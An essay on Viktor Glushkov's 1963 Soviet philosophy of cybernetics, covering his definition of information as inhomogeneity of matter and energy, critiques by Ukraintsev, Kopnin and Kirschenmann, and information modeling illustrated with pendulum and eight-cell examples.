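# Viktor Glushkov on Information, Information Modeling and the Machine Modeling of Thought

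## Glushkov and Soviet philosophy in 1963

Viktor Glushkov (1923–1982) was a Soviet mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv and led much of the country's work on computers. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living organisms. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. In 1963 Glushkov published two articles in *Voprosy filosofii* ("Problems of Philosophy"), the main Soviet philosophy journal. In the January issue he asked whether a machine can model human thought. In the October issue he asked what sort of knowledge people gain from a model that reproduces an object's behavior but not its material make-up. His readers worked within a single official philosophy, dialectical materialism, which largely determined the objections a theory of thinking machines had to meet.

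Glushkov came to computers from pure mathematics. He left school in the mining town of Shakhty in June 1941, according to a biography by the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute (KPI), and worked in the mines during the war before studying engineering in Novocherkassk and mathematics in Rostov. V. A. Kitov (2023), in *Pioneer of Informatics and Cybernetics*, lists solving a generalized form of Hilbert's fifth problem, a question about continuous groups, among his main achievements. He defended his doctorate at Moscow University on 15 December 1955, according to the *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which he dictated in the last weeks of his life. The next year he took over a computing laboratory in Kyiv with at most forty staff. It became the Computing Center of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences and then, in 1962, the Institute of Cybernetics. By then he was also a vice-president of the Academy.

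Glushkov had no special training in philosophy, only the university examination in dialectical materialism and his own reading. Pikhorovych and Samarskyi (2022), in *Evolution of Philosophical and Socio-Economic Views of Academician Victor Glushkov*, quote his taped account to a Kyiv journalist. He said he took up philosophy in the eighth grade, starting with Lenin's *Materialism and Empirio-criticism*. He found it hard at that age but kept at it until he understood every term. Before the tenth grade he read Hegel on the history of philosophy and the philosophy of nature. He never reread Hegel, even for the examination, because he remembered all of it. Counting back from June 1941, he would have been about fifteen when he read Lenin and about sixteen when he read Hegel.

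Glushkov is the only source for this story, and we can't know how much a schoolboy learned from Hegel's philosophy of nature. He himself thought the reading had helped him. In the late 1950s, many scientists were promising that machines would translate better than professional translators within five years. Glushkov refused to make such forecasts, and he thought this was perhaps because he had studied philosophy.

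### Dialectical materialism and the theory of reflection

Dialectical materialism, which goes back to Marx and Engels, holds that matter is primary, that consciousness derives from it, and that the world develops through contradictions. It also holds that changes of quantity become changes of quality at certain points. On this view, living things therefore obey laws not found in mechanics, and human society obeys laws not found in biology.

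Soviet philosophers took their theory of knowledge from a book by Lenin that Glushkov had read at fifteen. Lenin published it in 1909 against the followers of Ernst Mach and Richard Avenarius, who treated physical things as complexes of sensations. He answered that sensations copy a world that exists whether or not anyone senses it. He then had to explain how matter, which for the most part senses nothing, ever comes to sense. He supposed that all matter has a property akin to sensation but distinct from it. He called this property reflection, meaning the capacity of one material system to reproduce features of another. On this view, a footprint in wet sand is a crude form of reflection and human knowledge is the highest form.

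The usual Soviet word for the theory of knowledge was *gnoseology*. English translators tend to write "epistemological" for "gnoseological", as in *Information Models in Physics* (1964), a reply to Glushkov's October article. The word carried particular weight for readers of Lenin, who had argued that matter and consciousness are absolute opposites only within the basic gnoseological question of which comes first, and that outside it the opposition is relative. So a Soviet philosopher who saw "gnoseological" in a title would expect to learn how the subject related to the reality it reflects, and whether the author had treated matter as primary.

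### The charges of idealism and mechanism

Philosophical mistakes had once been dangerous in the Soviet Union. In the Soviet textbook *Dialectical Materialism*, Mitin (1934) lists among the book's aims a struggle on two fronts, against "mechanism" and "Menshevik idealism", and treats both as the philosophical basis of deviations from the Party's general line. Mechanism meant explaining the higher forms of matter by the laws of the lower ones. "Menshevik idealism" was the Party's label for a school of Hegel scholars that it accused of separating philosophy from practice. By 1963 a philosophical mistake was no longer a political crime in the same way, but the terms were still in use, and a theory of thinking machines was open to both accusations.

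Wiener himself supplied the material for the charge of idealism. In *Cybernetics* he wrote: "Information is information, not matter or energy." He added that no materialism which failed to admit this could survive. To a Soviet reader this looked like a third kind of thing in the world, neither material nor mental, and a materialist who admits such a thing has given up the claim that matter comes first. (Glushkov's reply was to define information as a measure of how unevenly matter and energy are distributed in space and time.)

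The machine modeling of thought also drew the charge of mechanism. If a machine can do what a brain does, the objection went, then man looks like a machine, as the French materialist La Mettrie had said in the eighteenth century, and the qualitative leap from dead matter to social, speaking human beings disappears.

The position was awkward because answering the charge of mechanism tended to invite the charge of idealism, and vice versa. Someone who says that thought is just a physical process in a brain or a circuit sounds like a mechanist, but someone who says that the pattern matters and the material does not starts to sound like an idealist.

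### From pseudoscience to an approved science

Soviet writers made both charges in the early 1950s. Krushanov (2021) describes the two best-known attacks in *Towards the History of Cybernetics in the USSR*. In 1953 *Voprosy filosofii* published "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", signed "Materialist". The entry on cybernetics in the fourth edition of the *Short Philosophical Dictionary*, published in 1954, called it a "reactionary pseudoscience", an ideological weapon of imperialism, and a form of mechanism that ignored the qualitative differences between kinds of object.

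Krushanov doubts that philosophers ever ran a campaign against cybernetics. He argues that after Stalin died in 1953, nobody was in a position to order one while the succession was undecided. He also repeats a story, from a single unnamed informant, that the deputy of a leading computer designer wrote the dictionary entry. But whoever wrote the attacks, a philosophy journal and a philosophical dictionary printed them, and the scientists who defended cybernetics explicitly blamed philosophers.

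Those scientists were the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Alexei Lyapunov and the military computer specialist Anatoly Kitov. Kitov had read Wiener's book in 1951 in the closed library of a design bureau, and from 1953 he and Lyapunov lectured on cybernetics at research institutes to build support for it. In 1955 the three men published "The Main Features of Cybernetics" in *Voprosy filosofii*, no. 4, the first favorable account in the Soviet scientific press. The English version that Flores (2022) published in *Soviet Cybernetics* shows how they dealt with each charge.

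They argued against idealism by comparing information with energy. The concept of energy had allowed physicists to treat all natural phenomena from one point of view and to reject false theories such as phlogiston. They expected a common measure of information to play a similar role in the study of how bodies interact. They called the idea of modeling nervous processes with electronic systems "profoundly materialistic". They even quoted Wiener's offending sentence, and took it to mean that a machine's "thinking" comes from the program a human puts into it, not from its construction. This is a generous reading, since Wiener was making a claim about what materialism must admit.

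They accepted that neurons resemble relays, in that each either fires or does not, but warned their own side against simplistic, mechanistic uses of the analogy. A machine, they argued, can reproduce only "separate, narrowly directed processes" of thought and will no more replace the brain than an excavator replaces hands. The article made cybernetics respectable partly by conceding that machines would never fully reach human creativity.

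Official backing followed quickly. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a council on cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an admiral and engineer, and by 1962 the council had a philosophical section. *Soviet Cybernetics Technology* (Ware and Holland, 1963), a collection of translations for the US Air Force, includes the preface to *Philosophic Questions on Cybernetics*, a Soviet volume of 1961. The volume grew out of discussions that a Party academy and an engineering institute organized together in 1958 and 1959. According to the preface, enthusiasts and critics started far apart and drew closer. The preface still maintains that laws of control found in technology apply to organisms only with reservations, and to society with even more. Andrei Kolmogorov, the leading Soviet mathematician of his generation, took a bolder position early in 1962, arguing in a supplement to *Izvestia* that thinking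 and feeling machines could surpass man.

Glushkov set out his own view in *Cybernetics, a Powerful Factor in Scientific Technical Progress*, a 1962 article that reached American readers in translation in January 1963. He defines cybernetics as the science of the general laws by which complex control systems transform information. He adds that it does not deny the "enormous qualitative differences" between a machine, a nervous system and an economy. Cybernetics studies what these systems have in common and leaves their differences to the special sciences. This is his defense against the charge of mechanism, and unlike the defense of 1955, it places no limit on what machines can do. He also holds that all human intellectual activity ultimately amounts to transforming information, and that universal digital computers can in principle carry out any such transformation.

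Glushkov reported that, according to preliminary figures, the planning apparatus would need the whole adult population of the Soviet Union by 1980 if it kept growing by hiring people. Pikhorovych and Samarskyi think this problem motivated his philosophy of thinking, since he wanted to automate mental work in order to manage production.

### The Moscow conference of 1962

Soviet research institutes ran "philosophical seminars" for their staff. Gerovitch, in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, describes one at the Mathematical Institute in Moscow, whose mission in 1954 was to instill correct ideological principles in mathematicians. In 1962 the seminars of the Academy's institutes held a joint conference on the philosophical questions of cybernetics. Semkov (1962), in *The Philosophical Questions of Cybernetics*, reports more than 1,000 participants, over 200 of them from outside Moscow;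 an unedited American translation of the report gives the dates as 1–2 July. Berg opened the conference and asked for an evaluation of cybernetics from the standpoint of dialectical materialism.

According to Semkov's summary of the talk "Thought and Cybernetics", Glushkov concluded that an artificial system can model any form of human thought on the informational plane, meaning only as a transformation of information, and that machines running ordinary stored programs are enough for this. This conclusion dropped the 1955 limit on what machines could model.

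Glushkov said that the question of whether a machine can be "smarter" than its maker needed a dialectical treatment. A person may be able to teach a machine a procedure that the person cannot carry through. Even in simple programs, the next step depends on earlier results, so a machine can arrive at facts its programmer did not know. In his boldest example, a machine given the rules of heredity, mutation and natural selection, but not the physical processes on Earth, could in theory pass through every stage of evolution in informational form, up to as high a form of consciousness as one likes.

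Semkov adds that the Kyiv computing center had tried this on a limited scale with "very interesting results", but gives no details. Malinovsky, in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, quotes a former employee who remembered programs on the center's "Kiev" computer that simulated the evolution of a group of automata, which confirms that experiments of this kind took place. They were very far from producing consciousness, and the claim about consciousness was a deduction from what computers can do in principle.

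Kolmogorov went further than Glushkov. He wanted definitions of life and thought that assumed nothing about the underlying physical processes, and he concluded that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being should count as a thinking being. Glushkov's words "on the informational plane" leave open whether the model thinks or only reproduces what thinking does with information.

At the conference, the philosopher I. B. Novik proposed a way to reconcile these ideas with Lenin. If information is ordered reflection, then it is inherent in matter, and brain and machine can be compared by a shared objective measure. Semkov recalled another passage in *Materialism and Empirio-criticism*, where Lenin treats the similarity between the differential equations of different fields as a sign of the unity of nature. By that reasoning, finding common laws in brains and machines was consistent with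 materialism. Semkov writes that the conference's discussion of "the brain and the machine" showed there was not yet a sufficient basis for a clear answer.

### The texts of 1962–1966

Pikhorovych and Samarskyi list nineteen publications by Glushkov, including translations, that deal wholly or partly with philosophy. Most appeared in the five years starting in 1962. The table lists the publications from those years, with titles in English except for the German translations.

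| Date | Title | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | "Intelligent Machines" and Human Mental Activity | *Radianska shkola*, no. 2, pp. 87–91 |
| 1963 | Thinking and Cybernetics | *Voprosy filosofii*, no. 1, pp. 36–48 |
| 1963 | The Modeling of Thought Processes | *Priroda*, no. 2, pp. 3–13; English translation 1964 |
| 4 July 1963 | Thinking and Cybernetics | *Izvestia* |
| 1963 | The Gnoseological Nature of Information Modeling | *Voprosy filosofii*, no. 10, pp. 3–18 |
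| 1964 | On Cybernetics as a Science | In the volume *Cybernetics, Thinking, Life*, pp. 53–62 |
| 1964 | Die gnoseologische Natur der Informationsmodellierung | German social-science journal, no. 3 |
| 1965 | Gnoseological Foundations of the Mathematization of Science | Kyiv, 25 pages; German translation the same year |
| June 1965 (symposium) | Logic and Cybernetics | In the volume *Logic and Methodology of Science*, pp. 5–8 |
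| 1966 | On the Gnoseological Foundations of the Mathematization of the Sciences | In the volume *Dialectics and Logic of Scientific Knowledge*, pp. 406–412 |
| 1966 | Thinking and Cybernetics | Moscow, 32-page pamphlet |

Three of these works are easy to confuse. "Thinking and Cybernetics", in the first issue of *Voprosy filosofii* for 1963, is about the machine modeling of thought, as is the Moscow talk of the same title. "The Gnoseological Nature of Information Modeling", in the tenth issue (October), is about scientific models in general and how they relate to their objects. "On Cybernetics as a Science", a chapter in a collective volume of 1964, is about what cybernetics studies. The German version of the October article made it available to readers outside the Soviet Union within a year. Pikhorovych and Samarskyi give its pages as "10–315", an obvious misprint.

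Glushkov used the title "Thinking and Cybernetics" for a journal article, a newspaper article and a pamphlet as well as for the talk. When Pikhorovych and Samarskyi quote from a work of this title, they cite a four-page reprint from 2003. The January journal article is thirteen pages long, so the reprint is probably the *Izvestia* piece or an abridgement, and its sentences are not reliable evidence of the journal article's wording.

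## Information as a measure of inhomogeneity

Glushkov answered Wiener by defining information "in its most general sense" as "a measure of the inhomogeneity of the distribution of matter and energy" in space and time. In the same sentence he also called it "a measure of the changes that accompany all processes taking place in the world". Inhomogeneity here means unevenness.

The sentence comes from Glushkov's 1964 essay "On Cybernetics as a Science". A St. Petersburg Polytechnic lecture, *Introduction to Professional Activity* (2022), quotes both halves and cites the essay. Levin (2024), in *What Is Information?*, quotes the first half from the same essay, though he dates the volume to 1986. Neither cites the October 1963 article, and whether Glushkov had already used the definition there remains unsettled, so it is safer to date the definition to 1964.

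### The definition clause by clause

The words "in its most general sense" leave room for narrower concepts, such as the one telephone engineers use.

The word "measure" is hard to interpret. Levin asks whether it means a unit of measurement and, if not, what it means. The obvious reading is that a measure is a number, as temperature is a measure of how hot a body is. In that case, Glushkov has defined the amount of information as an amount of unevenness. But his sentence gives no formula or unit, so nobody could use it to calculate the information in a stone or a letter.

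In Glushkov's view, information measures how unevenly matter and energy are distributed, so a perfectly uniform world would contain none. Information is a feature of how matter and energy are arranged, not a kind of either or a third thing alongside them. A materialist can therefore accept Wiener's remark that information is neither matter nor energy without giving up materialism.

"In space and time" covers both the uneven distribution of ink on a printed page and the changing current in a telegraph signal. The clause about changes is broader. "All processes" includes a river freezing and a star burning, so under this definition information exists everywhere in nature, whether or not anyone receives it. It is less clear whether the two clauses describe the same quantity. The St. Petersburg lecture paraphrases Glushkov's measure as one of "inhomogeneity, diversity or changes", which leaves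 open whether these are one quantity or three.

### Shannon's measure and Wiener's remark

The American mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon published his theory of information in 1948. He considered a source that can send any of several messages, each with its own probability *p*. The average information per message, in bits, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the possible messages. For a fair coin H is 1 bit. For a coin that always lands heads it is 0, since nobody learns anything from the toss. Kuzenkov (2024), in *Definition of Information in Computer Science*, points out that Shannon never defined information itself. He defined only its quantity, as a fall in H.

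Shannon's H describes a set of possible messages, so a single physical state has no H of its own. The St. Petersburg lecture gives the example of a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the four input combinations are equally likely, 2 bits go in. The output is 0 three times out of four, so only about 0.81 bits come out and the circuit loses about 1.19. If some inputs become more likely than others, these figures change even though the circuit is the same. Glushkov's measure uses no probabilities and depends only on where the matter and energy are.

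Other Soviet mathematicians also looked for measures of information that did not depend on probability. Kolmogorov (1965), in *Three Approaches to the Definition of the Concept "Quantity of Information"*, begins by counting possible values. A variable with N possible values has an entropy of log₂ N, and naming its actual value conveys that many bits. This approach still requires counting alternatives, which Glushkov's definition does not.

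Wiener's concept involved a receiver from the start. Ukraintsev (1963), in *The Concepts of Reflection and Information in Cybernetics*, quotes him describing information as the content we obtain from the outside world as we adapt to it. Ukraintsev also quotes the passage that leads up to Wiener's phrase "not matter or energy". In it, Wiener observes that a computer uses very little energy in a single operation, so energy is a poor measure of its work. He then denies that a mechanical brain secretes thought as the liver secretes bile, a claim earlier materialists had made about the brain. In context, he was mainly denying that thought is a substance or a form of energy.

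Ukraintsev accepted that much, but he shared the usual Soviet worry that defining information only by what it is not allows for a third kind of thing, neither material nor ideal (belonging to consciousness). He thought the engineer A. Kharkevich had made this mistake in 1962 by calling information an "immaterial object".

### What a materialist gains

The Dutch philosopher Peter Paul Kirschenmann studied these debates at an institute in Switzerland. In *Problems of Information in Dialectical Materialism*, Kirschenmann (1968) explains why Soviet writers wanted information to exist without a receiver. Information had seemed to belong to conscious beings. If it exists independently of them, it is as objectively real as matter, and conscious beings only use what nature already contained. This makes it easier to believe that consciousness developed out of matter, and it suits Lenin's view that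 all matter has the property of reflection.

Kirschenmann doubts that the gain is real. The methods of information theory work in many fields, but this shows only that the fields share an abstract structure. An idealist could equally take that structure as evidence that ideal forms hold the world together. He also rejects the argument that computers process information without involving any mind. A computer runs independently of people, he argues, only because people designed it that way.

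His point about structure seems right. Glushkov can define information as physical, but he cannot then cite its physical nature as evidence for materialism, because his definition already includes it.

### A test with eight cells

A small example shows how the definition might work. It is an illustration and not Glushkov's own. Suppose a box has eight equal cells and contains a fixed amount of energy, and let *p* now stand for the share of the energy in each cell. Shannon's formula can be applied to any shares that add up to one. Kuzenkov applies it to the shares of different species in an animal community, and notes that a lower H means a more uneven distribution. With eight cells H is at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits, so we can measure unevenness as

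U = log₂ 8 − H

| Where the energy is | H (bits) | U (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally in all eight cells | 3 | 0 |
| Equally in four cells | 2 | 1 |
| Equally in two cells | 1 | 2 |
| All in one cell | 0 | 3 |

So far this fits Glushkov's words, since there is no information when the energy is spread evenly and most when it is all in one place. But U also depends on the size of the cells. If the energy is divided equally among cells 1, 3, 5 and 7 of eight, U is 1 bit. Merging neighboring cells in pairs leaves four larger cells, each with a quarter of the energy, and U falls to 0 although the energy has not moved. If all the energy is at a single point, U rises by one bit each time the cells are halved, without limit. The box therefore has no definite amount of information until someone chooses a scale. A materialist could reply that physics supplies a natural scale, but Glushkov does not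 name one in his sentence.

The clause about changes also causes difficulty. If all the energy jumps from cell 1 to cell 5, U is 3 bits both before and after the jump. If the two moments are counted together, as sixteen cells in space and time, the total is still 3 bits, whether the energy jumped or stayed where it was. On this formula, at least, unevenness in space and time is a different quantity from the amount of change.

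U also leaves out what the information is about. U is 3 bits whichever cell holds the energy. Kuzenkov uses a chessboard to make the same point about Shannon's measure. Learning that a piece stands on e2 gives log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and so does learning that it stands on c4, but the information is different.

Finally, a share of energy is not the probability of a message. Suppose each cell contains a lamp and exactly one is on. If the lit lamp is chosen at random each time, each look gives an observer 3 bits. If it is always the same lamp, the observer learns nothing after the first look. U is 3 bits in both cases. U can also be low when the lamps convey information. If a ship's crew agree that all eight lamps glowing equally means "fire" and a single lit lamp means "all clear", the even glow is the most important message, but its U is 0.

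A different formula would remove some of these problems. For example, one based on differences between neighboring cells could distinguish energy in cells 1 to 4 from energy in cells 1, 3, 5 and 7, which U cannot. But no formula for the unevenness of a single physical state can show what that state is about or how likely it was. Glushkov's definition works better as an account of what information requires, since lamps that could never differ from each other or change over time could not carry a message.

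### Does all matter have information?

Soviet philosophers disagreed about whether information belongs to all matter (the attributive view) or only to systems that involve control (the functional view). Glushkov's definition puts him on the attributive side, but few of the arguments were aimed at him. Ukraintsev's article, published in early 1963 before Glushkov's essay came out, does not name him. The Kyiv philosopher Pavel Kopnin cites him in 1964, but only on the machine modeling of thought. Kirschenmann does not discuss him by name either, though all three make arguments that bear on his definition.

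Ukraintsev agrees with Lenin that all matter has reflection, but argues that information also requires something to store, transmit and process it. He thinks this happens only where there is control, meaning the process by which a complex system adapts to changing conditions without breaking down. Living things were the first such systems, and people later built machines that do the same.

He tests this against Novik's proposal that information is ordered reflection. The tides reflect the motion of the Moon in a very orderly way, and sea breezes reflect the alternation of day and night. Yet nothing in the sea or the air stores or uses these regularities, so in his view they involve no information. He also rejects Novik's definition of control as putting any object in order according to an objective law. By that standard, water freezing into ice and the planets moving around the Sun would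 be control, and so would everything else.

Ukraintsev also argues that a command inside a control system concerns something that has not happened yet, whereas a reflection in lifeless matter can only reproduce what has already acted on it. Another of Ukraintsev's arguments is that information has a quantity, whereas reflection has only a degree of accuracy. A thermometer that shows −20° in air at −20° reflects the temperature accurately, but it makes no sense to ask how much reflection there is.

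Kopnin (1964), in *Theory of Knowledge and Cybernetics*, follows Ukraintsev and quotes his definition. He says that information is a concept of one special science, as the reflex is a concept of physiology, and so cannot replace the philosophical concept of reflection. One billiard ball dents another by hitting it, not by sending it a signal, whereas the smell of food is a signal to an animal because the animal uses it to find the food. Masses of stars have reflection but no information, because they lack the necessary organization. This is not entirely consistent with the previous page, where Kopnin says, while arguing that information cannot be ideal, that it is also found in phenomena of inanimate nature. He may have been thinking of machines, but his wording is broader.

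Starlight is a hard case for both men. Astronomers work out what a star is made of from a pattern in its light, which was there long before astronomers were. On the functional view, the pattern became information only when someone could use it, while on the attributive view it always was information. Both sides agree on the physical facts. Ukraintsev says that when differences of energy in a system disappear, its parts become less able to reflect one another. So he also thought unevenness mattered, but he connected it with reflection, while Glushkov connected it with information. To this extent, the dispute is about which word to use.

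The best-known defender of the broad view was the philosopher Arkady Ursul. Kirschenmann cites Ursul's 1965 article "On the Nature of Information" as an example of defining information as a structural property, such as the diversity of material things and processes. He also cites it for the argument that this definition is more fundamental, since it is structures that pass from one thing to another in reflection. Levin quotes a fuller formula from the 2010 edition of Ursul's book *The Nature of Information*, which may not match the 1965 wording. This formula defines information as "reflected diversity", the diversity that one object contains about another. Under Glushkov's definition, by contrast, a single object can have information without relation to a second.

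Kirschenmann thinks definitions like Ursul's are far too general because they fail to pick out what is special about the processes that cybernetics studies. In his view, a structure is not information just because it can pass from one thing to another. He is only partly persuaded by Ukraintsev, because a signal need not be part of any control process. But a signal always belongs to a signaling system, and he considers this enough reason to deny that all matter has information.

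Kirschenmann's complaint about generality applies fully to Glushkov. Unlike some of his other objections, it does not depend on his belief that the human mind is spiritual, which no Soviet materialist would have granted. Kirschenmann also sees something worthwhile in the broad view. He says that if its defenders took the knower into account again, they could ask a real philosophical question, namely what makes the structures of the world knowable at all. Glushkov's idea of information as unevenness would be a reasonable start on an answer.

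Kirschenmann is harsher about attempts to connect information with thermodynamics, which he calls empty speculation. Landauer's principle, which the St. Petersburg lecture describes, counts against so sweeping a judgment. Under this principle, erasing one bit from a memory must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so there is a physical connection. But the principle concerns a record in a memory, and it does not show that a gas or a star contains information when nothing is keeping a record of it.

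Glushkov's case for modeling thought on machines does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. Ukraintsev counts the contents of a machine's memory as information and holds that the content stays the same whichever physical process carries it, provided the process does not distort it. A philosopher can therefore deny that stars have information and still agree that a brain and a computer can both process it.

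### Later use of the definition

In the St. Petersburg lecture, written for students of artificial intelligence, the lecturer presents Glushkov's measure as an alternative to Shannon's and Kolmogorov's and asks students to compare them. Unlike Glushkov, the lecturer treats information as an attribute only of the part of reality that people can think about.

Levin includes Glushkov's sentence in a list of faulty definitions by eminent people. He blames the faults partly on the difficulty of the question and partly on the definitions coming from physicists and mathematicians, who lack philosophical training. But the list also includes Ursul, whom Levin describes as the founder of Russian philosophical research on information. Levin agrees with Glushkov on the main question, that lifeless things have information. He defines it as the form, structure or relations in one object that can pass to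 another, as a seal leaves its shape in wax. The seal keeps its shape afterwards, whereas a hot stone that warms another loses heat. Glushkov's definition leaves out this difference between information and energy.

Kuzenkov's mathematical definition also relies on inhomogeneity. He starts from Shannon's formula and from fuzzy sets, which things can belong to partially. He defines information as the result of a mapping between two sets, in which a more uneven distribution over the first produces a more uneven distribution over the second. The second distribution is therefore about the first, a relation that the eight cells lacked. This definition is close to Ursul's "reflected diversity", with a formula added.

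In Kuzenkov's main example, several species share a habitat and reproduce at different rates. The fastest species' share of the population gradually approaches one, and H falls toward zero. One can then tell from the numbers of animals which species is best adapted, even if nobody has measured the rates. Kuzenkov also uses the model to find the highest point of a function. The computer keeps testing new points, increasingly near the best ones found so far. It can stop once H falls below a chosen level, because it has then obtained a chosen amount of information about where the highest point is.

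## What an information model is

Glushkov's article "The Gnoseological Nature of Information Modeling", from October 1963, takes up the question of how a computer program can stand in for a pendulum, an economy or a brain, which a measure of unevenness does not explain. Without the article's full text, one has to piece its argument together from two later works. Zhdanov's 1964 reply, *Information Models in Physics*, opens with a summary of Glushkov's position, and the philosopher Ilya Novik quotes three sentences from page 14 of the article in *Cybernetics and Questions of Methodology* (1967).

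### Informational and dynamic

According to Zhdanov, Glushkov examined the informational and dynamic aspects of the models that natural scientists now build. Zhdanov considers both aspects important. Glushkov used "dynamic" to mean that scientists model an object's behavior and functions more than its material structure. Zhdanov adds that such models may also be called functional, as distinct from structural models, which describe objects statically.

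The simulated evolution Glushkov described at the 1962 Moscow conference helps explain the word "informational". The program tracks what turns into what, but not what anything is made of. So an information model reproduces how an object behaves or processes information, whatever the model is made of.

"Functional" is a wider term than "informational". In *Kibernetinio modeliavimo vieta bendroje modeliavimo tipų klasifikacijoje*, a Lithuanian article on classifying models, Kunčinas notes that Novik stressed the functional side of cybernetic models and Glushkov the informational side. Kunčinas treats cybernetic modeling as a special case of functional modeling because it reproduces only the functions of information processing and control. An artificial heart is a functional model because it pumps blood as a heart does. A program that computes the timing of the heartbeat without pumping blood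 is an information model.

In physics, functional and structural models are less distinct than Zhdanov's terms suggest. Kocsondi (1970), in *A tudományos modellek és a modell-módszer fogalmáról* ("On the Concept of Scientific Models and the Model Method"), mentions Rutherford's and Bohr's models of the atom as steps toward knowing its structure. But Bohr's model also accounts for behavior, namely the light that hydrogen emits, so a single model can be both structural and dynamic. Glushkov's position, as Zhdanov summarizes it, allows for this because it concerns only what scientists mainly model.

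### Three models of a pendulum

A pendulum illustrates the idea, though the example is not Glushkov's. Suppose a heavy ball hangs on a four-meter cable and somebody wants to know how it will swing. An engineer could draw the pendulum to scale and note its length, weight and materials. The drawing is a structural model, a static description of how the pendulum is built, so the reader has to work out the motion separately.

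A workshop could instead build a copy a quarter of the size. For small swings, the time of one full swing is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length and g, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.81 m/s². This gives about 4 seconds for the original and 2 seconds for the copy, so whoever times the copy has to double the result. The copy swings for the same reason as the original, because gravity pulls on a hanging weight. Air friction slows a small ball proportionately more, however, so the copy comes to rest after fewer swings.

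A program needs only two changing numbers: the angle θ between the cable and the vertical, in radians, and the rate ω at which that angle changes. For each short interval Δt it computes

new ω = ω − (g/L) sin θ · Δt

new θ = θ + (new ω) · Δt

If the ball starts at rest at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and Δt is 0.1 seconds, the machine calculates the next three angles as 0.1951, 0.1855 and 0.1713, without using a physical pendulum.

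| Model | What it reproduces | What it leaves out | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale drawing | Shape, proportions, list of materials | All motion | Measure the parts |
| Working copy | Shape and motion, through the same physical causes | Size, true timing, true rate of slowing down | Time both pendulums and apply the scaling rule |
| Program | Successive angles and speeds | Material, weight, shape, air, the force itself | Check the arithmetic, then compare the angles with measurements |

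The program can go wrong in two ways, so checking it takes two steps. After 0.3 seconds, the exact solution of the equation is 0.178 radians, whereas the program gives 0.171. If the programmer shortens the interval to 0.01 seconds, the program gives 0.178 and the discrepancy almost disappears. But the equation ignores air resistance, so the computed pendulum swings forever, while the real one stops. Somebody has to watch the real pendulum to find this error, because improving the arithmetic would not reveal it.

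Kocsondi regards the pendulum's equation as a description of the pendulum, not a model of it. The equation becomes a model when somebody uses it to study something else, such as an oscillating electric circuit, whose charge follows the same law as the pendulum's angle for small swings. Kocsondi also counts mathematics as a model when researchers analyze it in place of the object and learn something new about the object. By this criterion, the program is a model of the pendulum when a person runs it to find out where the ball will be.

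### Machines that can run any model

An electric circuit can model a pendulum even though the two are made of different materials, so models of this kind do not require a digital computer. But a circuit's parts determine which equation it obeys, so an engineer who wants to model something else has to rebuild the circuit, whereas with a digital computer the engineer only has to change the program.

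Novik illustrates the difference with machine tools. On an early production line, the shape of the cams and levers determined what each machine made, so a new product required new machinery. In a copying machine, a probe follows a template and the cutter repeats its movements, so workers only need to change the template. In a machine tool with program control, they change a tape of numbers instead. At each stage, the machine's function depends less on how it is built.

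Glushkov considered the universal digital computer "a fundamentally new step". In the passage Novik quotes, he writes that these machines, like the brain, are universal instruments for information modeling. Given enough memory, they can run any dynamic information model. He adds that one should not suppose that their structure copies the human brain's. The comparison is thus functional. Brain and computer can both run models of many different things, but this does not imply that they are similar inside.

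Kunčinas makes the idea more precise by separating the model from the machine. The computer is a universal modeling device, and the model is the state of its elements and the way that state changes. The same computer can therefore model a pendulum and later a railway timetable.

Glushkov's claim is about running models, not finding them. A universal computer can carry out any procedure that somebody has written as a program. Physicists know the rule for a pendulum, so they can easily write a program for it. Nobody in 1963 had such a rule for the brain, and a machine with unlimited memory would not have provided one.

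Besides memory, speed is also a practical limit. Novik cites an aphorism, which he attributes to Richardson, that one can calculate tomorrow's weather exactly, but it takes a month. He thought modern methods had overcome this difficulty, and he agreed with the mathematicians Israel Gelfand and Mikhail Tsetlin that a rough answer in time can be better than an exact one that comes too late. Still, a machine that can run a model in principle may be too slow to be useful, and the condition Glushkov states in this passage covers only memory.

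### Novik on functional similarity

A model need not share the original's material or structure, but it must resemble the original in some way. Novik calls this likeness "isofunctionalism" and presents it as a generalization of isomorphism, the mathematical term for sameness of structure. Two systems are isofunctional if they respond to inputs with corresponding outputs. His example is a water tap, a neuron and a diode, an electronic part that passes current in only one direction. All three work on the principle of "all or nothing", so one model can cover them all. Novik says this holds only approximately; a tap, for example, can be half open.

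Novik's account supports Glushkov's claim by explaining how a machine can model something it does not resemble. A cybernetic model leaves out the object's material and the chain of causes inside it. Novik says such a model can cover very many kinds of things, but its depth does not match its breadth. He defends it as a first approach to complicated systems, one that yields a relative but objective truth that later research can develop. He answers the worry that this separates function from causes by saying that, in very complex systems, the same function is based on a group of similar causal structures.

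Novik also counts algorithms, not just equations, as models. Many complex systems have no equation that anyone can solve in general form. For these, he says, the model can be a procedure that describes the sequence of operations in the system. The pendulum program already works this way, moving from one state to the next without ever solving the equation as a whole.

The term "isofunctional" alone does not make clear that similarity of function comes in degrees. Kunčinas takes from the German philosopher Georg Klaus a distinction between analogies of results, activity, structure and material. He says cybernetic models usually rely on an analogy of results and only sometimes on one of activity. Suppose a programmer stores a list of angles measured during one swing of the pendulum and has the computer print them in order. The printout matches that swing at least as well as the calculation does.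 But the list is useless for a longer cable or a different starting angle, whereas the calculation still works. Two models can therefore give the same results in one test and differ greatly in how much we can learn from them about the object.

### Reflection without contact

A footprint reflects a foot because the foot pressed into the sand. The pendulum never touched the computer, so it is not obvious that, under Lenin's theory, a program can reflect the pendulum or count as knowledge of it. The status of models was disputed before computers existed. Voloshin's Moscow dissertation, *The Epistemological Status of Computational Experiments* (2025), begins with the physicist Pierre Duhem's opposition to James Clerk Maxwell, who had tried to build a mechanical model of electromagnetism.

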